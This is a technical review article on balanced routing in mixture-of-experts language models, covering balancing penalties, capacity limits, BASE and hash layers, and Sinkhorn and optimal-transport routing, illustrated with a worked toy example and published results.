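# Balanced Routing by Construction in Mixture-of-Experts Models: Matching, Optimal Transport, Expert Choice and Computed Prices

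## Why expert load becomes uneven, and the first remedies (2017–2021)

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers hold many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each piece of input. A small learned function, the router, determines which ones run. This lets a model hold many times more parameters while the computation per piece of text stays roughly the same. The idea dates from the early 1990s. Since 2017 it has become a common way to build large language models, including Mixtral-8x22B with 141 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion.

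Without a balancing mechanism, a router tends to send most of the text to a few experts and leave the rest nearly idle. One broad remedy is a balancing penalty (most papers call it an "auxiliary loss"), a term added to the training objective that grows as the experts' workloads become more uneven. The other is built-in balance, where the rule that assigns text to experts gives each expert its share regardless of the router's scores. The penalty became the default, but built-in schemes have repeatedly returned as rivals since 2021. They also raise the questions of whether the balance lasts after someone fine-tunes the model or changes its architecture, and whether a fixed rule counts as self-regulation or just as an external limit.

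### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, that vector passes alternately through attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which handles each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with E of them, usually identical in shape but with separate weights. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) did this in every other layer of a translation model and reached 600 billion parameters.

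For a token with vector x, the router first multiplies x by a learned matrix, which yields one routing score $h_i(x)$ for each expert i. The softmax function then turns the E scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E}e^{h_j(x)}}$$

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest values and skips all the others, which is where the saving comes from. Each of the k experts processes x, and the layer's output is the sum of their results, each weighted by its $p_i(x)$:

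$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}p_i(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced this recipe, now called token choice because each token goes to its own highest-scoring experts. Most of the paper's language models used four experts per token. Lepikhin and colleagues used at most two, and *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) used only one. Some versions of token choice also rescale the k weights so that they add up to one.

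A toy case with four tokens, two experts and k = 1 makes the trouble visible. Suppose the router produces these scores:

| Token | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | 5 | 4 |
| t2 | 4 | 1 |
| t3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| t4 | 2 | 0 |

Every token scores higher with A, so all four go there. The chosen scores add up to 14, the highest possible total, because each token has its best expert. An expert's load is the number of tokens it processes in a batch, the set of tokens that the model handles together. Here A has a load of 4 and B a load of 0, so half of the layer's parameters go unused.

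### How the imbalance grows

A single uneven batch matters mainly because the router's scores change during training. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes, because a token the router doesn't send to it gives it no gradient, and so no correction to its weights (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*). So A gets better at all four tokens while B stays as it was at the start. The router trains at the same time, and because A now does more to reduce the error, the router's updates raise A's scores further.

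Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever had already described this loop in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013). Experts that happen to do best on the first few examples get larger weights, so they receive more training, which increases their weights further. Shazeer and colleagues saw the same loop in their own networks. It ends in routing collapse, in which a few experts receive nearly all tokens and the rest stop learning.

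*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reduces the problem to two experts and one variable, keeping only the exact softmax formula and a positive feedback. These are enough to produce several stable states, an abrupt jump from even to uneven load, and hysteresis (the load does not simply return when the condition that caused the jump is reversed). The model leaves out top-k selection, the data and most of what happens in real training, so it establishes only a possible mechanism.

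Uneven load also slows the model down, apart from any effect on learning. Large models spread their experts over many processors, which is called expert parallelism. At each mixture-of-experts layer, every token is sent to the processor that holds its expert, and the results are then sent back. The layer cannot finish until the busiest processor does, so the others wait. In an ordinary transformer, an engineer knows in advance how much data each processor will handle. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022) note in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* that this is no longer true with routing, because the amounts depend on how the router assigns the tokens in each batch.

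These two problems can occur separately. Collapse damages quality slowly over a whole training run, while an overloaded device slows the step in which the overload happens, even if every expert has trained well. Li adds that an even load helps throughput but does not show that the experts have learned usefully different things.

The usual yardstick for imbalance, MaxVio (short for maximal violation), comes from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. It is the load of the busiest expert divided by the average load, minus one:

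$$\text{MaxVio}=\frac{\max_i \text{Load}_i}{\overline{\text{Load}}}-1$$

A MaxVio of zero means perfect balance. In the toy case the average load is 2 and the busiest expert has 4, so MaxVio is 1. If each expert sits on its own device and computing time grows in proportion to load, the expert computation takes 1 + MaxVio times as long as it would under perfect balance, which here is twice as long. Wang and colleagues compute MaxVio both over a whole validation set and over single training batches, because uneven batches can average out to an even total, but the hardware still has to process each uneven batch.

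### The balancing penalty

Shazeer and colleagues added two terms to the training loss. An expert's "importance" is the sum of its weights over the batch, and the first term penalises the squared coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of importance across experts. Experts with equal importance can still have unequal loads, because one may receive a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. The second term therefore targets load directly. Load is a token count, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. To get a smooth estimate of load, they added random noise to the scores before selection and replaced the count with the sum of each token's probability of being sent to the expert under a fresh draw of noise.

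They then trained the same model, which had 256 experts and ran four per token, with different strengths of the two terms. Each run made ten passes over a news corpus of about 829 million words. Without either term, the test perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, where lower is better) was 39.8, and the busiest expert carried 17.80 times the average load (a MaxVio of 16.8). With at least one of the terms, perplexity fell to 35.6 or 35.7, and the busiest expert carried between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average.

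A ratio of 17.80 is still short of complete collapse. With four experts out of 256 chosen per token, the ratio could reach 64, so the busiest expert was processing a little over a quarter of all tokens. Even so, the imbalance hurt performance considerably. In a neighbouring experiment on the same corpus, a balanced model with only 32 experts reached a perplexity of 39.7, about the same as the unbalanced model with 256. These were small recurrent networks, which transformers have since displaced, so the results are now of historical interest. But the gap of about four points between the unbalanced model and the balanced ones is unlikely to be due to chance, because five balanced settings, some with weights a hundred times larger than others, all landed within 0.1 of each other.

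The version that most later models use is simpler. Lepikhin and colleagues wanted to minimise the mean square of the fraction of tokens that each expert receives. Since that fraction is a count and has no useful derivative, they kept it as one factor of the square and replaced the other with the expert's average softmax weight, which does have one. Fedus and colleagues put the result in its now standard form:

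$$L_{\text{balance}}=\alpha\cdot E\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{E}f_i\,P_i$$

Here E is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that the layer sends to expert i, and $P_i$ is the average over the batch of $p_i(x)$, the softmax value for expert i. The coefficient α sets the penalty's weight relative to the main objective of predicting text. Under perfectly even routing, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals 1/E, and the factor E makes the penalty equal α for any number of experts.

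The gradient flows only through $P_i$. If one changes a score by a tiny amount, the highest-scoring expert almost always remains the highest-scoring expert, so $f_i$ does not change at all and its derivative is zero. At an exact tie it jumps, and has no derivative. $P_i$ is an average of softmax values and responds to every small change in the scores. In the update, then, $f_i$ acts as a fixed weight. Working the derivative through the softmax for one token x, in a batch of T tokens, gives

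$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial h_i(x)}=\frac{\alpha E}{T}\;p_i(x)\Big(f_i-\sum_{j}f_j\,p_j(x)\Big)$$

The bracket compares expert i's share of the load with the average share, weighted by this token's probabilities. Expert i's score for the token goes down if its share is above that average and up if it is below.

In the toy case $f_A$ is 1 and $f_B$ is 0, and the softmax of the scores in the table gives $P_A$ ≈ 0.80 and $P_B$ ≈ 0.20. The penalty is about 1.59α, compared with α under even routing. The downward push on A's score is proportional to $p_A(1-p_A)$, which is 0.24 for t3, 0.20 for t1, 0.10 for t4 and 0.05 for t2. The push is therefore strongest for the tokens with the smallest gap between the two experts, which seems like the right order. All four tokens of this batch still go to A, because the penalty changes the router's weights, which can affect the assignment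 only in later batches.

A low penalty does not prove that the load is even. Fedus and colleagues state that the penalty is lowest under uniform routing, which is true when f and P are equal, but they can differ. Suppose there are two experts, and of every four tokens, three score slightly higher with A while the router assigns the fourth to B with near certainty. Then f is (0.75, 0.25), P is about (0.375, 0.625), and the penalty is about 0.875α, which is less than the α of an even load. Training would not stay there, because the gradient would lower A's score for the three undecided tokens.

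It is hard to choose a good value for α. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01. Wang and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and zero on a model of a later design. They found that small values allowed routing collapse and large ones noticeably worsened the model's predictions. At their compromise of 0.001, MaxVio over the whole validation set was 0.72 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.52 for one with three billion. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) reports the average MaxVio of each layer in models trained with the penalty. It ranges from 0.90 to 1.17 with 16 experts and from 2.18 to 2.50 with 64, where the busiest expert has more than three times the average load. The last two papers use the penalty as a baseline for their own methods, and a stronger setting would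 probably have improved balance but reduced model quality.

The choice of tokens used to count $f_i$ also matters. Most training software counted it over a micro-batch, the handful of text sequences that one device processes at once. If all of them are computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly over every expert, which discourages specialisation by subject. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, instead pooled the counts over the global batch, which holds hundreds of sequences from mixed sources. For a model with 3.4 billion parameters, the average perplexity improved from 8.167 to 8.038, and some experts became clearly specialised towards one domain. When they counted $f_i$ over a random sample of the global batch only as large as a micro-batch, perplexity was 8.041, so the gain came almost entirely from the variety of the tokens rather than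 their number. Part of the penalty's harm to quality seems to have come from requiring evenness within a single kind of text.

The penalty may be responsible for only part of the final balance. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026), which tracks the training of two open models, OLMoE-1B-7B and OpenMoE-8B, estimates an effective balancing strength of 8.5 at the end of training, while the explicit penalty accounts for only 0.64. This suggests that the penalty establishes the balance and ordinary training then maintains it. The estimate depends on the paper's own theoretical model of routing, so it is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the collapses described above, which happened in runs where the penalty was weak or absent from the first step. Few teams have tried to train without the penalty altogether, and *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still lists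 it as a standard remedy.

### Capacity and dropped tokens

A penalty that works on average gives no assurance about the next batch, and the hardware of 2020 needed one. Google's TPU processors required engineers to fix the size of every array before the program ran, so each expert had to have a buffer of a set length, however many tokens the router might send it. Lepikhin and colleagues therefore combined the penalty with a capacity, the maximum number of tokens an expert may process in a batch. Fedus and colleagues write it as

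$$\text{capacity}=\frac{\text{tokens per batch}}{\text{number of experts}}\times\text{capacity factor}$$

A capacity factor of 1 leaves room for exactly an even share, and anything above 1 is slack.

The layer fills the buffers in order, keeping a running count for each expert. GShard places the first choices of all tokens before any second choices. It uses a token's second expert only with a probability that depends on that expert's weight, which saves room when the expert would contribute little. It also splits the batch into groups, each with a fixed slice of every expert's capacity, so that many devices can route in parallel. When both of a token's experts are full, the layer drops the token. No expert processes it in this layer, but its vector still passes to the next layer through the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

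With a capacity factor of 1, each expert in the toy case can take two tokens. A accepts t1 and t2, so the layer drops t3 and t4, and the total score falls from 14 to 5 + 4 = 9. The other devices now wait half as long for A, but B is still idle because the cap only limits the load on busy experts and doesn't send tokens to empty ones. A also accepts tokens in order of position, regardless of score. If the same four tokens had arrived in reverse order, A would have kept t4 and t3, for a total of 5.

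Loosening the cap to a factor of 2 lets A take all four tokens and restores the 14, but the layer then reserves eight places for four tokens. In general, a factor of 2 leaves at least half of the capacity unused and still does not rule out overflow, as Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slicing and Dicing*. In the Switch Transformer experiments with 128 experts, cutting the factor from 2.0 to 1.0 raised the speed from 860 to 1,000 examples per second and moved the log perplexity after 100,000 steps only from 1.554 to 1.561 (lower is better). Dropped tokens were typically below 1%, and Fedus and colleagues credit the good balance behind that to a sufficiently strong penalty. The tighter cap therefore did little harm largely because the penalty had already balanced the load well.

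A simple remedy is to send overflow tokens to experts with spare capacity. Fedus and colleagues also tried this, in a method they called No-Token-Left-Behind. A token whose first-choice expert is full goes to its second choice, and the step can repeat until almost no tokens are left over. In the toy case, t3 and t4 move to B, both experts have a load of 2, and the total score is 5 + 4 + 2.5 + 0 = 11.5. Fedus and colleagues expected better and more stable training but found no benefit. They guessed that a network learns which tokens go with which experts, and that breaking the association does harm. They did not test this, but the toy case suggests a plausible cause. t4 loses two points by moving to B, while t1, which would lose only one, stays with A because it came earlier. A rule that considered all the tokens together could choose better. This is the idea behind the balanced assignment,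 the highest-scoring assignment in which every expert has an equal load.

Later software removed the need for fixed buffers, and Li and colleagues found a small but consistent gain from routing that drops no tokens across more than 2,000 training runs. But without a cap, the busiest device can again delay the others.

Hard constraints on balance are older than either the penalty or the cap. Eigen and colleagues limited how far any expert's share of the weights could exceed the others' in the first part of training, then removed the limit for the rest. For some of their translation models, Shazeer and colleagues used a rule under which each expert takes an equal number of its highest-scoring tokens from the batch, because their hardware at the time ran faster that way. Since a model in use may not have a large batch to choose from, they also had to train a cut-off score for each expert to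 approximate the rule.

The penalty encourages balance by adjusting the router's weights, and therefore its scores, over many batches. The scores still determine where each token goes, so the load becomes as even as α and the data allow. A built-in rule imposes balance by changing the assignment itself, so every expert gets its share of the current batch however lopsided the scores are. For the four tokens in the table, the penalty leaves all of them with A in the current batch and may shift t3 or t1 after enough updates. A built-in rule sends two of them to B immediately, but we still need a way to choose which two.

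## Balanced matching and optimal transport (2021–2022, with later refinements)

To decide which two tokens leave A, we can treat the whole batch as a single optimisation problem. Take T tokens and E experts, and let $z_{ti}$ equal 1 if token t goes to expert i and 0 otherwise. The balanced assignment solves

$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{E} z_{ti}\,h_i(x_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}z_{ti}=k,\qquad \sum_{t}z_{ti}=\frac{kT}{E},\qquad z_{ti}\in\{0,1\}$$

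The first constraint gives each token k experts, which must be k different ones because no $z_{ti}$ can exceed 1. The second gives each expert a load of exactly kT/E. (If that isn't a whole number, some experts take one token more than others.)

In the toy case, there are six ways to send two of the four tokens to each expert. The best split depends only on how much more each token scores with A than with B, which is 3 for t2, 2 for t4, 1 for t1 and 0.5 for t3. It sends t2 and t4, which have the largest differences, to A and the other two to B, for a total of 4 + 2 + 4 + 2.5 = 12.5. This is 1.5 points below the unbalanced assignment, which scored 14, and 1 point above the overflow rule that moved t3 and t4, which scored 11.5.

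We can get the same assignment by subtracting a price p from all of A's scores and sending each token to whichever expert now scores higher. If p is below 0.5, every token stays with A. Between 0.5 and 1, only t3 leaves. Any price between 1 and 2 also moves t1, which balances the load. Above 2, t4 leaves too.

The result also has the highest total score of any balanced assignment. At a price of 1.5, every token already has its best price-adjusted score, so no assignment can have a higher adjusted total. Every balanced assignment puts exactly two tokens on A, so the price lowers all their totals by the same 3 points and doesn't change which is highest. The argument extends to any number of experts with one price each, and several later methods start from it.

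When there are only two experts, sorting the tokens is enough to find the price. Finding prices for 128 experts is harder because changing one expert's price shifts tokens among many others, and the layer has to solve the problem again at every training step.

### BASE layers and the auction

*BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) introduced a mixture-of-experts layer built around this problem, with k = 1. The "balanced assignment of experts" (BASE) layer needs no capacity factor or balancing penalty, so there is no α to tune, and it never drops a token in training.

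They solved the problem with an auction algorithm, which treats the experts as bidders and the tokens as goods. A token's value to an expert is its score minus the token's current price, which starts at zero. In each round, every expert bids for the T/E tokens with the highest value to it. Its bid on each token is the token's value minus the value of the best token outside this set, plus a tiny increment. The highest bidder holds the token for now, and the token's price rises by the amount of the bid. The rounds continue until every token has a bid.

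In the toy case each expert bids for two tokens. A's two best are t1 and t2, and t3 (worth 3) is next, so A bids 5 − 3 = 2 for t1 and 4 − 3 = 1 for t2. B's two best are t1 and t3, and t2 (worth 1) is next, so B bids 3 for t1 and 1.5 for t3. B wins t1 although A has the higher score for it, because B's alternatives are worse. The prices are now 3 for t1, 1 for t2, 1.5 for t3 and 0 for t4, which has no bid yet. In the second round t1 is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to A, the same as t4. The tiny increment in t1's price breaks the tie, so A bids for t4. Every token now has a bid, and the auction ends with the assignment found above.

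The prices here are for tokens, whereas the price between 1 and 2 was for an expert. The assignment problem has both kinds, one for each constraint, and either set determines the assignment if there are no ties.

The stopping rule also guarantees equal loads. Each of the E experts makes T/E bids, for a total of T, so if every token has a bid, each has exactly one. Because some auctions take very long to settle, the code of Lewis and colleagues switches to a cruder greedy rule after 100 rounds. The stopping condition stays the same, so the loads are still equal, but the total score may be below the maximum.

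Solving one problem for the tokens on all devices would be too slow. In the main experiments, 128 GPUs each held one expert and processed two sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 262,000 tokens. Each GPU therefore solved its own problem for its 2,048 tokens and sent 16 of them to every expert, which made the overall load equal too.

This shortcut has the same drawback as counting the penalty over micro-batches. Neighbouring tokens usually come from the same document, so each auction would spread a single subject over all the experts. Lewis and colleagues therefore added a step before the auction in which each device sends an equal number of randomly chosen tokens to every other device, so that each auction works on a random mixture. In BASE, this requires an extra round of communication before the expert layer and another after it to restore the original order.

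The matching itself can't train the router, because its output changes in jumps, as a token count does. The scores learn through the layer's output instead. If a is the expert assigned to token x, the layer returns

$$y=x+\sigma\big(h_a(x)\big)\,\mathrm{FFN}_a(x),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Gradient descent raises the score $h_a(x)$ when the expert's contribution reduces the prediction error and lowers it when the contribution increases the error. The sigmoid σ depends only on the assigned expert's score, while a softmax weight also depends on all the other experts' scores. This probably softens the effect of forced assignments. If the matching sends a token to an expert with a score of −3, the expert's output gets a weight of about 0.05 and the token passes through almost unchanged, although the expert still does the full computation for it.

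At test time, Lewis and colleagues dropped the matching and sent each token to its highest-scoring expert, because a matching over a whole sequence lets later tokens influence earlier ones.

### BASE against the penalty-based models

Lewis and colleagues compared BASE with their own versions of Switch, which sends each token to one expert, and Sparsely Gated MoE, their name for the older design of Shazeer and of Lepikhin, which sends each token to two. Both baselines used a penalty weight of 0.01, with a capacity factor of 1 for Switch and 2 for Sparsely Gated MoE. Every model trained on a corpus of roughly 100 billion tokens for about two and a half days on 128 V100 GPUs, so faster models processed more text.

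| Model | Total parameters | Shared by all tokens | Tokens per second in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | 44.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 545,000 |
| Switch | 52.5 billion | 1 billion | 469,000 |
| Sparsely Gated MoE | 52.5 billion | 1 billion | 292,000 |
| Ordinary dense model | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 600,000 |

BASE reached a better validation perplexity than Switch and about the same as Sparsely Gated MoE. It only matched dense models on 8 GPUs but clearly outperformed them on 32 and 128.

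These models differed in more than their assignment rule. Switch and Sparsely Gated MoE each had twelve expert layers, one in every other transformer block, while BASE had a single expert layer in the middle, with much deeper experts. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that BASE was fast because it communicated less often. With only two BASE layers of half the size, the speed fell to 475,000 tokens per second, about the same as Switch with twelve, so each matching was slow. BASE performed about as well as the best penalty-based model when each used its own architecture, and better than Sparsely Gated MoE when both had a single deep expert layer. These results made matching a credible alternative in 2021, but they don't isolate the value of exact balance.

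They also examined what the experts had specialised in. For many experts, the current input token predicted the assignment well. One expert was mostly assigned words such as "year", "billion" and "tonnes", another numbers, and another possessives such as "his" and "their". They suggested that if routing depends on such superficial signals, a simpler method might work as well.

### Hash layers: a fixed table

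Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, tested about the simplest method possible. Before training, they assigned each vocabulary entry to one expert in a fixed table. The token's identity alone determines its expert, though the expert still receives the full vector, including the context added by attention. The method uses no scores, router weights or penalty. DeepSeek-V4 later used the idea in some of its layers.

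A hash layer doesn't track expert load while it runs, so any balance has to come from its table. Roller and colleagues tried a random table and a balanced one. To build the balanced table, they took tokens in descending order of training-data frequency and assigned each to the expert with the lowest load so far. This evens out the load but can't equalise it, because a few tokens are extremely common and the table can't split a token between experts. If there are E experts and the most common token makes up a fraction f of the text, its expert's load is at least E·f times the average. With 64 experts and a token that accounts for 5% of the text, that is 3.2 times the average, or a MaxVio of at least 2.2. The bound grows with the number of experts. These loads are also averages over a corpus, so a batch of unusual text could be much less balanced.

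Even so, hash layers predicted text well. On a corpus of Reddit discussions, a model with one expert layer and 64 experts reached a validation perplexity of 23.16 with the balanced table. Switch reached 23.65 at the best of five penalty weights and 24.80 with no penalty, only slightly better than a dense model's 24.90. The gap was larger with 128 experts, where the balanced table reached 22.89 and Switch 23.52. With five expert layers of 16 experts each, the well-tuned Switch model did better, at 23.00 against 23.21 for the balanced table.

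The random table reached 23.22, almost the same as the balanced one, although its load was visibly less even. Routing can't collapse with a fixed table, because an expert with a small share of the load keeps that share for the whole run and can learn from it. Stable shares seem to have mattered more than equal ones for the prediction quality of these models. Equal shares would still matter for speed, as Roller and colleagues note.

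Roller and colleagues also compared hash layers directly with BASE, using the BASE code, data and settings in models with 4.5 billion parameters. The hash model was ahead at every point in training and made about 11% more updates per second, because it didn't need the random exchange of tokens. BASE became slightly unstable late in training, which they attributed to tokens still changing experts. The result was awkward for BASE, which finds the highest-scoring balanced assignment at every step but lost to a table that ignores the scores. A matching is only as good as the scores it maximises, and they concluded that perhaps no current method was routing particularly well.

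### From the auction to Sinkhorn routing

The second version of balanced matching allows fractions. Let $\pi_{ti}$ be the share of token t that goes to expert i, and add an entropy term that rewards spreading each token over several experts:

$$\max_{\pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{t,i}\pi_{ti}\,h_i(x_t)-\tau\sum_{t,i}\pi_{ti}\log\pi_{ti}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\pi_{ti}=1,\qquad \sum_t\pi_{ti}=\frac{T}{E}$$

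The temperature τ sets how strongly the objective rewards spreading, and as τ approaches zero the problem reduces to the balanced assignment with k = 1. The problem with τ > 0 is called entropy-regularised optimal transport. Optimal transport means moving given amounts from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the sources are tokens, the destinations are experts with equal capacity, and a high score counts as a low cost.

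To solve it, attach a multiplier $a_t$ to each token's constraint and a multiplier $p_i$ to each expert's, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi_{ti}$ to zero:

$$h_i(x_t)-\tau(\log\pi_{ti}+1)-a_t-p_i=0$$

Solving for $\pi_{ti}$, and choosing $a_t$ so that each token's shares add up to one, gives

$$\pi_{ti}=\frac{e^{(h_i(x_t)-p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(h_j(x_t)-p_j)/\tau}}$$

This is a softmax applied to the scores after subtracting a price from each. If all the prices are zero and τ is 1, it is the standard router's softmax, which solves the same problem without the equal-load constraint.

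The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the prices by rescaling a table. It starts with the values $e^{h_i(x_t)/\tau}$, one row per token and one column per expert, and divides each row by its sum so that the row adds up to one. Then it multiplies each column by the factor that makes it add up to T/E. The rows may then no longer add up to one, so it rescales them again, then the columns, and so on. The product of the factors applied to column i is $e^{-p_i/\tau}$, up to a constant shared by all the columns, so each column step adjusts the prices.

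In the toy case with τ = 1, the first row step gives the ordinary softmax shares, which add up to 3.19 for A and 0.81 for B instead of 2 each. To correct this, the column step raises A's price relative to B's by ln(3.19/0.81) ≈ 1.37. Further rounds bring the difference to 1.56, then 1.60, and it settles at about 1.61.

| Token | Score for A minus score for B | Share to A, ordinary softmax | Share to A after Sinkhorn |
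|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| t2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| t3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| t4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Total | | 3.19 | 2.00 |

A layer with k = 1 can't send 35% of a token to an expert, so it has to round the shares. Sending each token to the expert with its larger share assigns t2 and t4 to A, and t1 and t3 to B, which is the same assignment the auction found.

### What S-BASE gained and gave up

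Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, replaced the auction with this method because it was faster, and called the result Sinkhorn-BASE, or S-BASE. Lewis and colleagues had chosen the auction because it runs on GPUs more easily than the Hungarian algorithm, the classic method for assignment problems. But Clark and colleagues trained on Google's TPUs, with experts in every other layer. The auction updates its bids one after another, so they had to run it on the CPU, and it became a bottleneck. They estimated that the auction takes about $(TE)^{3/2}$ operations, compared with $TE$ for Sinkhorn, which consists of sums over rows and columns that accelerators handle well. S-BASE took 1% to 3% longer overall than Switch.

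In return they lost exact balance, for two reasons. First, they stopped rescaling once the row and column totals were within a combined 0.01 of their targets, in a table that adds up to 1. Second, they rounded the result, which can upset the balance much more. Suppose t4 scored 0.8 with B instead of 0, so that it prefers A by only 1.2 points. The balanced assignment is the same as before, with a price between 1 and 1.2. But Sinkhorn at temperature 1 gives a price of about 1.37, because A's total of 2 now includes sizeable fractions of t1, t3 and t4. Rounding discards these fractions and sends three tokens to B and only t2 to A, so MaxVio is 0.5 even though the table's columns are perfectly even. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces the price to about 1.10 and restores the balanced assignment, though very low temperatures cause numerical problems.

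Clark and colleagues reported that S-BASE still sent some experts too many tokens, though much less often than Switch did. They therefore kept two older safeguards. They limited each expert to twice the average load, with any overflow dropped at random during training, and they applied the balancing penalty to the router's choices before rescaling. S-BASE was competitive without the penalty, but training was less stable. With the penalty, its weight hardly mattered between 0.001 and 1, whereas Switch was very sensitive to it. S-BASE is therefore a hybrid in which the matching does most of the balancing, and the penalty keeps the raw scores from drifting so far that the matching constantly has to change the router's choices.

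### S-BASE, hash layers and reinforcement learning compared

Clark and colleagues trained 168 models to compare S-BASE with hash routing and with a router trained by reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning router, the choice of expert is the action, and the reward is how well the model then predicts the next token. Their hash layers used a simpler table than Roller's, choosing the expert by dividing the token's number in the vocabulary by E and taking the remainder. The models had 2 to 512 experts, were built on dense models of 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and were each trained on 130 billion tokens.

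S-BASE had the lowest loss at every model size, followed by reinforcement learning and then hashing. Reinforcement learning came close in the smaller models but depended heavily on its settings. All three methods brought smaller gains as the underlying dense model grew. To describe this, Clark and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\log L=a\log N+b\log\hat E+c\,\log N\,\log\hat E+d$$

where L is the loss, N is the size of the dense model and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted to level off at both extremes. More experts help as long as b + c log N is negative. Since c is positive, there is a size beyond which routing stops helping, and the fit puts it at 937 billion parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for reinforcement learning and 83 billion for hashing. The largest dense model in the fit had 1.3 billion, so the S-BASE figure extrapolates by a factor of about 700, and Clark and colleagues warn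 that all three depend strongly on the amount of training text. The order of the methods within the tested range is much better supported.

This seems to contradict Roller and colleagues, whose hash layers beat BASE. The number of expert layers probably explains most of the difference. Roller's direct comparison with BASE used one expert layer, and when Clark and colleagues also used only one, hashing did as well as S-BASE or slightly better. As they added expert layers, S-BASE kept improving while hashing levelled off. When they made S-BASE choose experts once, at the first expert layer, and reuse that choice in all the others, its advantage over hashing disappeared. So learned scores seem to help when each layer can route a token differently as its vector picks up more context, which a fixed table can't do.

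The study doesn't directly compare built-in balance with penalties, because none of its three methods relied on a penalty alone. Clark and colleagues chose S-BASE over Switch based on early tests, so the large sweep compares routing by matching with routing by a table and by reinforcement learning.

### When the data call for an uneven split

Kool, Maddison and Mnih (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation with Balanced Assignments for Mixtures of Experts*, independently developed the Sinkhorn idea at about the same time, along with a randomised version of the matching. They add random noise to every score and then solve the balanced assignment problem, so each draw gives a different but perfectly balanced assignment. As the noise shrinks relative to the scores, the result approaches the assignment used in BASE. By contrast, drawing each token's expert at random from its shares in Sinkhorn's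 table equalises the loads only on average, usually leaving them unequal in any one batch.

A matching that moves a token away from its preferred expert biases what the router learns, and earlier methods ignored this bias. Kool and colleagues corrected for it by weighting each token's contribution to the gradient by the ratio of the assignment's probability under the router to its probability under the matching. They compared this method with skipping the tokens that exceed an expert's capacity and applying a similar correction.

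The test used only 100 data points, two linear experts, and a target function that follows one line below x = 0.5 and another above it. Because the points were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the right solution gives about three quarters of them to one expert. Kool and colleagues expected balanced sampling to do at least as well as skipping, since it wastes no capacity. Instead, skipping was the only capacity-limited method to match training without a limit, while balanced sampling worked only with a lot of noise. They attributed this to the correction weights, which vary so widely that they cancel the benefit of using every token.

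When they instead multiplied each expert's output by its router probability, as is usual, training succeeded only with balanced sampling, the correction weights and a balancing penalty together. A problem with two experts is weak evidence about language models, and later large models don't use this kind of estimator. But it is a clear example of a task whose correct solution loads the experts unevenly. Built-in balance has to break up the correct grouping, which a weak penalty can leave intact.

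*Sparsity-Constrained Optimal Transport* (Liu, Puigcerver and Blondel, 2022) addresses the rounding problem instead. An entropy term makes every share positive, so each token is spread over all the experts and the layer has to discard most of the table. Replacing it with a squared term produces many exact zeros but doesn't control how many. The paper adds a hard limit of k nonzero entries per column, so that with tokens as columns, each token goes to at most k experts. The limit makes the original problem very hard, but its dual, the version expressed in prices, is easy enough to solve with standard gradient methods, though it gives the solution to a slightly relaxed problem. Increasing k makes the search for prices smoother and faster but the table less sparse. The limit removes most of the need for rounding but doesn't guarantee equal token counts, because the constraint equalises the total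 share each expert receives, and one expert could reach that total with many small shares and another with a few large ones.

### Selective Sinkhorn Routing

*Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses Sinkhorn matching sparingly because a Sinkhorn step doesn't train the router's weights in its setup, and the scores would gradually lose their meaning if every step used it. At each training step, each expert layer uses Sinkhorn with a probability typically between 0.1% and 1%, and ordinary token choice otherwise, with no balancing penalty. In a Sinkhorn step, the layer picks the k experts with the largest shares in a token's row of the Sinkhorn table and weights their outputs by those shares, rescaled to add up to one. Earlier Sinkhorn routers used the table only for selection. The method can also add random noise to the scores.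 Both Sinkhorn and the noise are off at inference.

On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with just over 100 million tokens, Nguyen and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Test perplexity | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 35.55 | none |
| Balancing penalty | 34.95 | 2.0% |
| Earlier Sinkhorn router | 35.32 | 72.5% |
| Selective Sinkhorn | 34.57 | 0.3% |
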